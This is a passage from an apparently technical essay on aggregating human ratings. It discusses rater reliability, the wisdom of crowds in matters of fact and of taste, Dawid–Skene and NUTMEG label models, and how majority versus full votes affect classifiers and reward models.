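$$\frac{\rho_1}{\rho_{\text{retest}}} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_p^2}$$

This is 91% for gender and 60% for dominance. Agreement about dominance is therefore low both because a rater's second rating differs a good deal from the first and because raters hold different views that last at least for the length of the experiment. With only ten raters per trait, these estimates are imprecise.

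Kramer and colleagues also calculated beholder indices, which give lower estimates of shared taste, 79% for gender and 45% for dominance. Some of the gap is probably due to raters spreading their scores differently. If one rater uses the whole scale and another stays between 3 and 5, the difference in spread doesn't affect their correlation, but it is counted as private taste in the variance calculation.

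The students also rated how much each face resembled their own mother or father, so each rater was in effect answering a different question. As expected, they hardly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.08 for unfamiliar faces. Alpha for ten raters was still 0.48, and by the Spearman–Brown formula it would be 0.90 for a hundred. The mean rating from a hundred students would therefore be highly reproducible, but it would correlate at only about 0.27 with another student's ratings.

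Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, found a similar contrast for voices, with about 30 raters per trait. Shared taste outweighed private taste in ratings of gender, age and health, which people can partly hear. The two mattered about equally in ratings of attractiveness, dominance, competence, trustworthiness and friendliness. For some of these traits, such as competence, stable disagreement may be lasting error rather than taste, as it may be in supervisors' ratings.

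### A reliability of 0.976 and an agreement of 0.40

Mean ratings can be reliable even when raters disagree, and this contrast is sharpest in a study of everyday photographs. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, Brielmann and Pelli (2019) asked 757 people online to rate the beauty of pictures from the Open Affective Standardized Image Set (OASIS), a public collection of 900 photographs of animals, objects, people and scenes. Each person rated 225 pictures, and each picture received between 104 and 368 ratings. When they split the raters into random halves a thousand times, the average correlation between the halves' mean ratings was 0.976. The average correlation between two individuals' ratings was 0.40.

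Both figures describe the same ratings, and they are roughly consistent. If individuals' ratings correlate at 0.40, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 between the mean ratings of panels with 52 to 184 people each, the size of the halves here. So the 0.976 mainly reflects the number of raters. Anyone who saw only the mean ratings could easily conclude that people agree about beauty.

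A reliable mean can also hide differences between groups. Men's and women's mean ratings correlated at 0.94 across the 900 pictures. Yet on a seven-point scale, women rated 12 of the 14 pictures of nude couples more than one point higher than men did. Random halves contain both men and women, so this difference does not lower the split-half correlation.

To separate taste from error, Brielmann and Pelli had another 59 people rate 45 of the pictures twice. They attributed 19% of the variance in beauty ratings to shared taste, 58% to individual taste, and 23% to unrepeatable variation. These percentages overstate the difference between shared and individual taste because they come from squared correlations. A squared correlation gives the share of the variance in one person's ratings that another person's ratings can predict, and those ratings also contain the other person's individual taste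 and error. The share that comes from the picture is the correlation itself, as the previous section derived. Kramer and colleagues also square their correlations, so an agreement of 0.37 about dominance becomes 14% shared taste in one of their two estimates.

Without squaring, the OASIS figures become about 40% shared taste, 48% individual taste and 12% error. Brielmann and Pelli's regression supports this correction. The pictures' mean ratings explain 36% of the variance in all ratings, and differences in raters' leniency explain 14%. If leniency is excluded, the mean ratings explain 36 of the remaining 86 percentage points, or 42%. After the correction, individual taste is roughly as large as shared taste, much as Hönekopp found for faces, rather than three times as large.

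### How much could be memory

Brielmann and Pelli's raters saw the pictures again in the next block of the same study, so some may have repeated scores they remembered. Some error would then be counted as taste. Agreement between raters would stay the same, because people can't remember one another's scores.

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a rater copies a fraction m of the first scores from memory and judges the remaining items afresh. If R is the true retest consistency, the observed value is about

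$$R_{\text{obs}} = m + (1-m)R$$

Raters with no private taste would have an R equal to their agreement with one another. For memory alone to raise that figure from 0.40 to about 0.88 in the OASIS study, raters would have had to copy 80% of their scores from memory, or the scores for 36 of the 45 pictures. This seems unlikely, but copying a smaller fraction could account for part of the 48%.

Memory is a weaker explanation for the paintings in the study by Leder and colleagues. Raters agreed with one another at about 0.20 and with themselves, a week later, at 0.71. For memory alone to explain this gap, they would have had to remember their scores for 64 of 100 abstract paintings that they had seen for a few seconds each, along with 100 faces.

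Kramer and colleagues did not warn students about the second block, to make them less likely to memorise their answers. Students still rated celebrities they recognised more consistently on retest, although agreement between students was no higher overall. Kramer and colleagues suggest that the students drew on existing opinions. If so, the extra consistency is partly real, because a long-held opinion is also a stable preference.

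Another test, which avoids the problem of memory, is whether a person's ratings of some pictures improve predictions of their ratings of others. If they do, the person must have tastes that carry over from one picture to the next.

### The form that differences take

*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) applies this test to ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. The datasets cover faces, artworks, photographs and jokes, and the tasks include rating items, judging similarity, and arranging faces on a screen. Higashi mainly asks what the differences between people consist of, because two datasets can have the same amount of private taste in very different forms.

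The models describe each item i by its position f on eight dimensions that all raters share. A neural network reads a few of a person's judgments and condenses them into four numbers, from which the model works out how that person k judges any item. Higashi compares four versions, each of which allows more kinds of difference than the one before. For ratings, they amount to

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{D0:}\quad & r_{i} = \textstyle\sum_d w_d f_{id} \\
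\text{D1:}\quad & r_{ki} = \textstyle\sum_d a_{kd}\, w_d f_{id}, \quad a_{kd} > 0 \\
\text{D2:}\quad & r_{ki} = \textstyle\sum_d w_{kd} f_{id} \\
\text{D3:}\quad & r_{ki} = \textstyle\sum_d w_{kd} f_{id} + u_{ki}
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose one dimension runs from abstract to figurative art. Under D0, everyone prefers figurative paintings equally strongly. D1 lets the strength of this preference vary from person to person, but not its direction. D2 also allows some people to prefer abstract paintings. D3 adds an offset for a particular item, such as a liking for one portrait that the shared dimensions can't explain.

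Higashi tests each version on people who were not in the training data. For the attractiveness of faces, the population model D0 correlated at 0.590 with a new person's ratings. D1, after using 20 of that person's ratings, correlated at 0.622 with the rest. For artworks, 20 ratings raised the correlation by 0.092, and 100 ratings raised it from 0.432 to 0.554. Differences in how people use the rating scale can't produce these gains, because each correlation is calculated within one person. Memorization can't either, because the model predicts ratings of items whose scores it has not seen.

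D1 beat D0 in eight of the ten datasets, although for photographs it needed 100 ratings per person. When people judged which faces look alike, the individual model predicted a person's choices better than the majority vote of about 23 other people did.

The gains are modest compared with the amount of private taste that retests suggest. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variance in a person's ratings that a model predicts. For facial attractiveness, the individual model adds about 4 percentage points to that share, whereas stable private taste made up 29% of the variance in Leder and colleagues' data. For artworks, D2 with 100 ratings adds about 14 points, whereas stable private taste made up 55% of the variance for their abstract paintings. The comparison is rough because the raters and pictures differ. Either retests overstate private taste, or most of it is too specific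 to learn from a person's ratings of other pictures.

### Reversed preferences in art

For faces, D1 was generally enough, since allowing reversals or item-specific offsets hardly improved the predictions. D2 had a small advantage in two datasets, which Higashi can't yet explain. This comparison can't rule out reversals, because D1 learns its own dimensions and can absorb some reversals that way. Higashi therefore also estimated each rater's weights from that rater's scores alone. In a dataset where 60 people each rated 5,500 faces, nobody's weights pointed the opposite way from the population's overall.

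If people differ only in how much weight they give each dimension, the mean rating correctly shows which end of every dimension they all prefer, but it can still rank two faces wrongly for a particular person. Suppose face A is one point better on the first dimension and face B is one point better on the second. A person who gives the dimensions weights of 2 and 1 prefers A, and a person who gives them weights of 1 and 2 prefers B.

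For artworks, by contrast, D2 predicted better than D1. In LAPIS, a dataset in which 553 people rated paintings and other works, D2's advantage grew from 0.011 with 20 ratings to 0.021 with 100. Raters differed most in their preference between abstract and figurative art, which accounted for 64% of the variance in their weights. The population leaned towards figurative works, but 28% of raters leaned towards abstract ones, so the mean rating reverses their preference on this dimension.

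The raters whose preference about abstraction ran opposite to the population's were one tail of a single-peaked distribution, not a separate group. The population's weight was only 0.62 standard deviations from zero, so some raters' weights had the opposite sign. A normal distribution with that mean would put 27% of people on the other side of zero. It would also make a typical person's preference, in either direction, about one and a half times as strong as the mean preference, because opposite preferences partly cancel. Averages of such ratings therefore understate how much people care about whether a painting is abstract. By a stricter measure, which takes all the dimensions together, 9.6% of raters had preferences opposed to the population's.

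Low agreement alone does not imply reversals. Raters agreed least about jokes, yet allowing reversals improved the predictions there by only 0.004 to 0.007.

The 28% does not hold for every set of ratings, even of the same artworks. When 129 university students in Japan and China rated 2,345 of the same works, the gain from D1 with 100 ratings was 0.028 instead of 0.123, and 3.1% of raters were in opposition under the stricter measure instead of 9.6%. Higashi cut the LAPIS data down to a similar size and still found large gains, so the smaller sample doesn't explain the difference. It may come from culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale, but two samples are too few to tell. The analysis was also exploratory, because Higashi formulated the four versions after analysing the first dataset.

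The students also rated fashion and landscape photographs, and those who disagreed with the majority in one domain were no more likely to do so in another. Demographic information would not have identified them either. The four numbers that the model inferred from a LAPIS rater's scores predicted a preference for abstract art very well but were unrelated to the rater's age, sex or stated interest in art. To identify the raters an average misrepresents, a researcher would need several ratings from each person in the relevant domain, with a rater identifier on every rating.

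## Crowd estimates: averaging with and without a true answer

Averaging earned much of its reputation on problems that have a right answer. At a livestock show in Plymouth in 1906, visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards, discarded 13 that were defective or illegible, and analysed the other 787. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) reported a median guess of 1,207 lb and a true weight of 1,198 lb.

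Both figures were slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's worksheets and found that the ox weighed 1,197 lb and the median guess was 1,208 lb. The old figures still appear, for example in Dietrich and List's *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026). The correction makes the crowd look even better, because the mean guess was exactly the true weight. Only one of the 787 competitors guessed it exactly. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb, so many competitors were far off.

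### The crowd-error identity

A short piece of algebra relates the error of a mean to the errors of the people behind it. Let n people make estimates g of a quantity whose true value is G, and let ḡ be the mean estimate. Each person's error has two parts:

$$g_i - G = (g_i - \bar{g}) + (\bar{g} - G)$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over people gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i - G)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i - \bar{g})^2 + (\bar{g} - G)^2 + 2(\bar{g} - G)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i - \bar{g})$$

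The last sum is zero, because deviations from a mean cancel. Rearranging what remains gives the identity:

$$(\bar{g} - G)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i - G)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i - \bar{g})^2$$

The squared error of the crowd mean equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their estimates. The regression loss for reward models follows the same identity, with the model's score in place of the truth.

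Suppose three people estimate 80, 100 and 150, and the true value is 100. The mean is 110, so the crowd's squared error is 100. The individual squared errors are 400, 0 and 2,500, which average 966.7. The deviations from the mean are −30, −10 and 40, so the variance is 866.7. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives the crowd's squared error, 966.7 − 866.7 = 100. In Galton's data the average squared error and the variance are both about 3,830, so the crowd's squared error is about zero.

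Writers on crowds call this the diversity prediction theorem, and machine learning researchers call it the ambiguity decomposition. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) credits it to Krogh and Vedelsby and applies it to teams of AI forecasters. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves it for weighted averages too.

### What the identity does not promise

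More diverse estimates don't necessarily make a better crowd, even though the variance enters with a minus sign. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, point out that the variance and the individual errors can't change independently. If the third person in the example says 180 instead of 150, the variance more than doubles, to 1,866.7. But the average individual squared error rises even more, to 2,266.7, so the crowd's squared error goes from 100 to 400.

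The identity also does not imply that the mean is more accurate than most individual guesses. If the true answer is 100, and four people guess 100 while a fifth guesses 200, the mean is 120. Its squared error is 400, far below the average individual squared error of 2,000, but four of the five people were closer to the true answer.

For the mean to end up near the truth, two further things have to hold. Everyone has to be estimating the same quantity, since a single G appears in every term. And their errors must not be shared, because averaging leaves a shared error in place, as the section on reliability explained. If the errors are independent, with a mean of zero and variance σ², the expected squared error of the crowd mean is

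$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The mean of 787 guesses with a standard deviation of 62 lb has a standard error of about 2 lb, so if Galton's competitors had no common error, we would expect their mean to be nearly perfect.

Shared errors seem to be common in economic forecasting. Reia and Fontanari examined almost 10,000 sets of forecasts by professional economists from a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia survey. The mean forecast beat every individual in fewer than 2% of cases and beat most of them in fewer than 70%. For simulated forecasters with no common error, the mean beat most individuals nearly every time. Real economists presumably read the same data and miss the same recessions. For forecasts of US output, the mean forecast's error also tended to be larger when the economists disagreed more.

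### Replacing the truth with each person's own liking

Now let 80, 100 and 150 be how much three people like a song. There is no longer a common G, because each person's liking is the right answer for that person. Any single prediction c for all three has an average squared error of

$$(c - 110)^2 + 866.7$$

When the three people report their tastes instead of guessing a weight, the mean, 110, is still the best prediction, but its average squared error across them is 866.7. This is the variance of their answers. When they were guessing, the same variance was the amount by which the crowd's squared error was lower than the average individual's.

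A larger crowd doesn't remove it. Let V be the variance of people's liking for the song. If someone predicts a new listener's liking from the mean of k other people, the expected squared error is V from the listener's own difference from the population mean, plus V/k from the accident of which people were asked:

$$V\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

One stranger's opinion gives an error of 2V, the average of ten strangers' opinions gives 1.1V, and the average of a million gives about V. Averaging can therefore at most halve the error, and most of the improvement comes from the first ten people. When people are instead guessing a weight and have no shared error, the error of their average is σ²/k, which goes to zero as k grows.

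The identity also holds if one listener's liking replaces G and the other people are the crowd. For the person at 100, the others' average squared difference is 1,450 and their variance is 1,225, so the squared error of their mean is 225. For the person at 150, the figures are 3,700 and 100, so the squared error is 3,600. Averaging other people's tastes reduces the error greatly for someone in the middle of them, but very little for someone at the edge.

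Liking is also harder to average than weight in pounds because rating categories may not be evenly spaced. Dietrich and List note that an average is meaningful only if the scale is fixed except for its zero point and unit, as temperature is. Five ratings of 4 have a mean of 4.0, while the ratings of 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 in the first section have a mean of 3.4. But if the top category stands for much more enthusiasm than the one below it and should count as 7, the mean of the divided ratings rises to 4.6, above 4.0. The median depends only on the order of the categories, so the divided ratings have the higher median on both scales. Galton preferred the median because a majority of voters would reject any other value as too high or too low.

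### When other people's opinions still help

People often don't know what they will like. Someone choosing a film from its trailer has to predict whether they will enjoy it, and other people's opinions can reduce the error in that prediction.

The two pools of raters from the section on reliability show when averaging works. Raters in pool A all want the same thing but judge carelessly, while raters in pool B judge carefully but want different things. We can treat a person's rating as a forecast of their own settled liking. The expected squared error of that forecast is the variance of rating error, which is 3 in pool A and 0.6 in pool B. In pool A, the mean of twenty other people's ratings has a squared error of only 0.15, so a person should ignore their own impression and follow the crowd. In pool B, the crowd's error is 2.55, more than four times the error of the person's own forecast.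 The crowd is still some help in pool B, because giving 80% of the weight to one's own forecast and 20% to the mean of a very large crowd lowers the error from 0.6 to 0.48.

Müller-Trede and three colleagues developed a similar theory in *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste* (2017). In their model, the gain from consulting a crowd depends on how similar its tastes are to the person's own, how diverse its members are, and how clearly a person can tell what they like (taste discrimination). *Taste Test*, a summary in IESE Insight from Müller-Trede's business school, describes the two experiments. In one, 108 people heard music in many styles and rated each piece for liking and familiarity. In the other, people watched clips from short films and predicted how much they would enjoy the whole films, then watched them a week later and rated their enjoyment. In both, a simple average of other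 participants' judgments was a useful predictor of one person's taste. Ten to fifteen opinions could be enough if the crowd was both similar and diverse, which fits how quickly the formula above levels off.

A newcomer to a genre gains from almost anyone's opinion, while someone who knows it well gains more from people with similar tastes. People seem to behave roughly this way. In the framework of *Receiving advice on matters of taste*, which reports four experiments on choosing music, more discriminating listeners are more inclined to prefer an adviser with similar tastes to the majority opinion.

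### How much of the gain is only caution

Müller-Trede and colleagues also divide the error of such predictions into three parts, in a formula that Fujisaki, Honda and Ueda (2022) set out in *A simple cognitive method to improve the prediction of matters of taste*. Let the predictions have mean M and standard deviation σ, let the target person's ratings have mean M′ and standard deviation σ′, and let ρ be the correlation between the two across items:

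$$\text{MSE} = (M - M')^2 + (\sigma - \rho\sigma')^2 + (1-\rho^2)\sigma'^2$$

The first part is the difference in general level. The second penalizes predictions that vary too much or too little from item to item, given how weakly they correlate with the target. The third is the error that remains because the correlation is imperfect.

Suppose everyone's ratings have the same mean and a standard deviation of 20, and any two people's ratings correlate at 0.3. If we use one stranger's ratings as predictions, the ideal spread is 0.3 × 20 = 6, but the actual spread is 20. The second part is therefore (20 − 6)² = 196 and the third is 364, for a total of 560. The mean of a very large crowd has a spread of 11 and correlates with the target at 0.55, so the second part is zero and the third is 280.

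Averaging has halved the error, but 196 of the 280 points saved, or 70%, came from making the predictions less extreme. Shrinking the stranger's ratings towards their mean would have saved those points without a crowd. Shrinking does not change the order of the ratings, so it would not help predict which of two songs the target person prefers. A reward model's scores are used mainly to rank responses, so a lower squared error can exaggerate how much averaging has improved the model.

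Fujisaki and colleagues found this pattern when they asked 543 adults about paintings and 56 students about 24 songs. Each person reported how much they liked an item and guessed how much the average person would like it. The average of a person's two answers predicted other people's liking better than the person's own liking did. For the songs, averaging the two answers reduced the penalty for spread from 207–303 to 89–146 but barely changed the part due to imperfect correlation.

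The further people's tastes were from the average, the worse they tended to be at guessing that average, with a correlation of 0.47 for paintings and 0.58 for songs. Asking annotators to judge for the typical user is therefore likely to work worst for annotators whose tastes differ most from that user's.

### Predicting who will laugh at which joke

Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017), in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, worked out for whom the crowd's average is a good guide. They used data from Jester, a website where people rate jokes from −10 to 10, and selected 14,000 users who had each rated all 100 jokes. In each simulated run, they divided the users into communities of 250, set aside 25 jokes, and predicted which joke in every pair of those jokes a user would rate higher. They based the predictions on the ratings of the other community members, and used 5 to 75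 of the remaining jokes to find whose sense of humour resembled the user's.

Two users' ratings correlated at 0.11 on average. Copying a random user predicted 54% of pairs correctly, little better than chance. The average rating of all users correlated at 0.33 with a typical user's ratings, which is the square root of 0.11, as expected from the reliability formulas. If ratings were normally distributed, the average would predict about 61% of pairs correctly.

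These averages hide large differences between users. The community's mean rating was right on more than 70% of pairs for users with mainstream tastes, but it did worse than chance for users whose tastes correlated negatively with other people's. Those users would have done better to choose the joke the crowd liked less.

One remedy is to rely on people with similar tastes, but finding them takes data. With five jokes in common, the best strategy for more than four-fifths of users was to average everybody, or everybody whose ratings correlated positively with theirs. Weighting people by similarity, or averaging the ten most similar, did better than the plain average after about 15 jokes. With 75 jokes, plain averaging strategies were best for only about 10% of users. Following the single most similar person was almost never best, because with so many candidates the closest match on a few jokes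 is often a coincidence.

So the average can be the best available prediction for a person even when tastes differ a great deal, because nobody knows enough about that person to do better. In many annotation projects, two annotators would share fewer than fifteen items. But the fifteen-item threshold comes from one set of jokes, and it was higher for mainstream users and lower for unusual ones. A few mainstream users with uniformly similar peers never gained from weighting.

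### Dawid–Skene: grading raters without an answer key

The methods so far treat raters as equally competent. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each rater's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Their method is still a standard tool for cleaning crowdsourced labels, and it assumes that every item has one true answer.

For yes-or-no labels it works as follows.

1. Make a first guess at the answers. For each item, take the fraction of raters who said yes as the probability that the true answer is yes.
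2. Treat those probabilities as correct and estimate each rater's error rates: how often the rater says yes when the answer is yes, and how often when it is no. Estimate the overall proportion of yes answers as well.
3. Recalculate the probability for each item with Bayes' rule, giving more weight to raters with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

If v is the vote of rater i on item j, and t is a possible true answer, step 3 is

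$$P(t_j = t \mid \text{votes}) \;\propto\; P(t)\prod_i P_i(v_{ij} \mid t)$$

The product assumes that raters err independently of one another once the true answer is fixed.

Suppose four raters say whether each of eight chatbot responses is good. Raters A, B and C like a friendly tone. Rater D doesn't care about tone and wants short answers. All four are consistent, except that C mistakenly rejects one friendly response.

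| Response | A and B | C | D | First guess | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, short (two of these) | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Friendly, long | yes | yes | no | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Friendly, long (C slips) | yes | no | no | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Formal, short (two of these) | no | no | yes | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Formal, long (two of these) | no | no | no | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

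In the first estimate, D says yes to 67% of good responses and 35% of bad ones, so D looks like a mediocre but useful rater. These figures change to 54% and 47% in the second round and end at 50% and 50%. A and B end with no errors, and C ends with one.

A rater who tossed a coin for every response would, on average, get the same score as D. D's score is 50% and 50%, so each of D's votes multiplies the probability of both answers by the same amount and has no effect, even when D agrees with everyone else. The method therefore treats the response with a two-to-two vote as almost certainly good. C did make a mistake, so the method is right about what A, B and C want. But D would give the same eight answers next week, which means the method has classified a settled preference as noise.

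More data would not help D, because extra responses of the same kinds would only make the 50% estimate more precise. A rater with the opposite taste to the majority fares worse. If someone says yes to 10% of the responses that the majority likes and 90% of those it dislikes, the method counts each of that person's yes votes as strong evidence that the response is bad.

None of this is a fault when the question has a true answer, such as whether a photograph contains a bicycle. A rater who says yes to half the photographs with bicycles and half of those without deserves no weight, however consistent they are. With tastes, the raters who score as accurate usually belong to the largest group. If three of the four raters had shared D's preference for short answers, the rater who preferred a friendly tone would have been scored as unreliable.

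### NUTMEG: a separate true answer for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, change the assumption that causes the trouble. Their model gives each item one true label per group of raters, and still estimates how careless each rater is. If rater i belongs to group g, the probability that the rater gives label a to item j is

$$P(a_{ij} = a) = \theta_i\,\mathbb{1}[a = t_{gj}] + (1 - \theta_i)\,\xi_i(a)$$

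The rater reports the group's true label t with probability θ, and otherwise picks a label from a personal habit ξ, such as nearly always clicking yes. Ivey and colleagues call the second case spam, whether or not the rater means any harm. An algorithm then finds the group labels and values of θ that best fit all the votes. The model extends MACE, which has the same two cases but only one true label per item.

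NUTMEG identifies careless raters by comparing them with others in the same group. If D and several other raters who prefer short answers formed a labelled group, NUTMEG could infer that the group approves of short answers and that D is reliable. It could not do this if D were the group's only member, because D's votes would be equally consistent with careful and random rating.

To test NUTMEG, Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels. Each item received five labels. They varied the share of items on which the groups truly disagreed from none to all, and the average rate of spam from 0 to 25%. Majority voting, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two related methods recovered the majority's labels well, but made more errors on the minority's labels as the groups disagreed on more items. NUTMEG recovered most labels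 for both groups. Its estimates of how careful each annotator was correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

The simulated annotators gave either their group's answer or a random one, exactly as NUTMEG assumes, so the test conditions were favourable. The test still revealed several weaknesses.

Accuracy was lower for the minority, and fell by about 4% on average as spam rose to 25%. The main cause is a shortage of minority labels. When a fifth of annotators belong to the minority and five randomly chosen annotators label each item, about a third of items have no minority label. NUTMEG can fill these gaps using other items on which the remaining groups gave the same answers, but the result is a guess about what the minority would have said.

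Small groups need many more labels. With 10% spam and real disagreement on 20% of items, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a minority of 30%. For a minority of 10%, even fifteen labels per item did not reach that accuracy. Someone who knew the majority's labels and assumed that the minority always agreed would already be right 80% of the time. Ivey and colleagues recommend recruiting enough people from each group instead of just collecting more labels.

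NUTMEG also overestimates disagreement between groups when it is very low and underestimates it when it is high, so a small estimated difference is weak evidence that two groups differ.

The method's most serious limitation is that someone has to supply the groups. Ivey and colleagues tested it on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouping annotators by gender, age, race or education. For politeness, classifiers trained on the method's group labels predicted each group's ratings better than classifiers trained on majority votes or on individual annotators' votes. For offensiveness, there was no significant difference. Annotators disagreed, for example, about whether an encouraging remark containing a swear word is offensive. Ivey and colleagues concluded that this disagreement did not correspond to demographic groups.

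In that situation NUTMEG has the same fault as the older methods. If a fifth of every age group likes short answers, grouping by age puts each of these people in a group that mostly disagrees with them, and the model treats their preference as spam. It would do the same to the liking for abstract art in Higashi's data, which was unrelated to age or sex. Researchers can instead group annotators by how they vote, which Ivey and colleagues mention but did not test. This would find the people who like short answers, but it could also find people who misread the instructions the same way and treat their mistake as a true label.

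## Crowd labels: training on the majority vote or on every vote

When people agree on the right answer, their labels differ only because they sometimes make mistakes. A majority label is then right more often than a single vote, but a model trained on majority labels can still be worse than one trained on all the votes.

### One true classifier, many careless raters

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2024), in *How many labelers do you have?*, work out the statistics of this case. They describe each item by a list of numbers x, its features. A list of weights θ, the same for every rater, gives the item a score θ·x, and the right answer is yes if the score is positive. Each rater votes independently, with

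$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$$

where σ is a curve that rises through 50% at a score of zero. In the simplest version σ is the logistic function for everyone. If x is the difference between the features of two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Raters may differ in how careless they are, which changes the curve, but nobody has a preference of their own.

Suppose m raters vote on each of n items. Cheng and colleagues compare two logistic regression estimates of θ, one from all the votes and one from only the majority label for each item. Using all the votes is equivalent to training on vote shares, by the argument in the section on reliability.

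They measure two kinds of error. The direction of θ determines which answer the model picks, so an error in direction leads to wrong answers. The length of θ determines how confident the model is. If the estimate is twice as long as it should be, the model picks the same answers but doubles every score. The main results below are for large m and normally distributed features.

| | Every vote | Majority vote |
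|---|---|---|
| Variance of the direction, correct curve | falls as 1/m | falls as 1/√m |
| Variance of the direction, wrong curve | levels off | falls as 1/√m |
| Length of θ, correct curve | correct | too long by a factor that grows as √m |

With the correct curve, having 25 times as many raters per item cuts the variance to 1/25 if the model uses every vote, but only to about 1/5 if it uses majority votes. In all these cases the variance also falls as 1/n, where n is the number of items. A developer who collects 10,000 votes and uses every one therefore learns the direction equally well from 10,000 items with one vote each or 2,000 items with five. If the five votes are reduced to a majority label, the 2,000 items give a less accurate estimate than the 10,000.

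The paper first appeared in 2022 and still seems to be a preprint. The computer science bibliography dblp lists it as one, and Duchi's publication list (2025) includes no journal or conference version.

### What the majority vote discards

A majority label carries information about an item's score only if the vote could have gone either way. If 70% of raters would say yes and 101 of them vote, the majority says yes practically every time. The same is true at 80% or 95%, so the label can't be used to tell these cases apart, although the vote count easily could. As m grows, majority labels remain informative only for items whose probability is within about 1/√m of one half. When scores are spread smoothly around zero, the fraction of such items is also about 1/√m, which explains the lost factor of √m.

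The loss is already large with five raters. Fisher information measures how precisely data determine a quantity. By this measure, a majority label from five people is worth 3.5 single votes when raters are evenly divided on an item. If each vote is right with probability 0.7, the label is worth 2.7 votes, and at 0.9 it is worth only 0.6 of a vote. At 0.9 the majority is right 99% of the time, so its label hardly ever varies, whereas a single rater dissents one time in ten, and those dissents help to estimate the score.

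Majority voting therefore does worst, compared with training on every vote, when items are fairly easy. When nearly every item is close to an even split, Cheng and colleagues find that majority labels do almost as well as the full votes. When very few items are close, adding raters can even make the estimated direction less precise, because the majority labels become almost perfectly consistent with the true classifier but also with many slightly different ones, and the data can't show which is correct.

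### Why majority votes inflate scores

Take a pair of responses for which each vote is right with probability 0.7. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the score difference is the log-odds of the label, log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. With three raters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

A model that fits these labels needs a score difference of log(0.784/0.216) = 1.29. With five raters it needs 1.64.

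| Raters per pair | Probability that the label is right | Fitted score difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 1.64 |

The responses and raters are the same in every row, so the score difference nearly doubles only because a panel's majority is more predictable than one person's vote.

Majority labels stretch the scores by a factor that differs from pair to pair, but a model with one set of weights can apply only a single factor. Cheng and colleagues prove that this single factor grows in proportion to √m, where m is the number of raters per pair. For normally distributed features, their formulas give a factor of about 0.91√m when m is large, so majority labels from 25 raters would stretch the scores by a factor of about 4.5.

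Scaling up every score by the same factor doesn't change which response ranks highest, so it doesn't affect rejection sampling that keeps only the top-scoring response. In reinforcement learning, however, doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. A developer who tunes β by trial and error would probably compensate without knowing the cause. Datasets with panels of different sizes are harder to correct, because the same split of opinion trains the reward model towards a score difference of 0.85 where one person voted and 1.64 where five did.

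Someone who knows that five raters voted, and that their votes follow a logistic curve, can work back from 0.837 to 0.7. Majority labels alone are not enough, because Cheng and colleagues show that for any other length of θ and any other number of raters, some curve would produce the same distribution of majority labels. Even when the curve and the number of raters, m, are known, the length becomes harder to estimate as m grows, because fewer labels go against the model. With normally distributed features, the variance of the estimated length grows as √m, while the variance of the direction falls. For many datasets, only the final labels were kept. The creators of ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, no longer have the votes behind its labels.

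### When the curve is wrong

The advantage of training on every vote depends on modeling the raters' mistakes correctly. Suppose raters click the wrong button 10% of the time, even on the clearest items. A logistic curve implies that mistakes on very clear items are extremely rare, so when a model is trained on every vote, each of these mistakes counts as strong evidence that its weights are wrong.

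More votes on the same items don't solve this, because the logistic curve cannot fit a 10% rate of wrong votes, however precisely that rate is measured. The resulting error in the direction depends on which items happen to be in the dataset, so the variance has one part that falls as 1/m and another that doesn't depend on m. Adding items reduces both. A majority vote removes most of the misclicks before training. If each of five raters is right 90% of the time, their majority is right 99% of the time. The variance with majority labels therefore continues to fall as 1/√m even when the curve is wrong.

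Training usually minimises a convenient loss, such as the logistic loss, instead of the misclassification rate that the developer cares about. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) shows that, in this situation, methods using aggregated labels can have better guarantees of reaching the right classifier than any possible with raw labels.

Developers do not have to choose between a wrong curve and a majority vote. Cheng and colleagues propose estimating the direction first, then using the votes to learn how the probability of a yes depends on the score, and finally refitting θ with the learned curve. This restores the 1/m rate. Raters of unequal skill can each have their own curve:

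$$P(\text{rater } i \text{ says yes} \mid x) = \sigma(\alpha_i\, \theta \cdot x)$$

Here σ is again the logistic function. A rater with α = 0 guesses, and a rater with a very large α is almost never wrong. If the α values can be estimated accurately, training on every vote with these curves also achieves the 1/m rate. Unlike in Dawid–Skene, the reliability estimates go into the training loss, and the votes stay separate.

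### Bluebirds, small photographs and simulated raters

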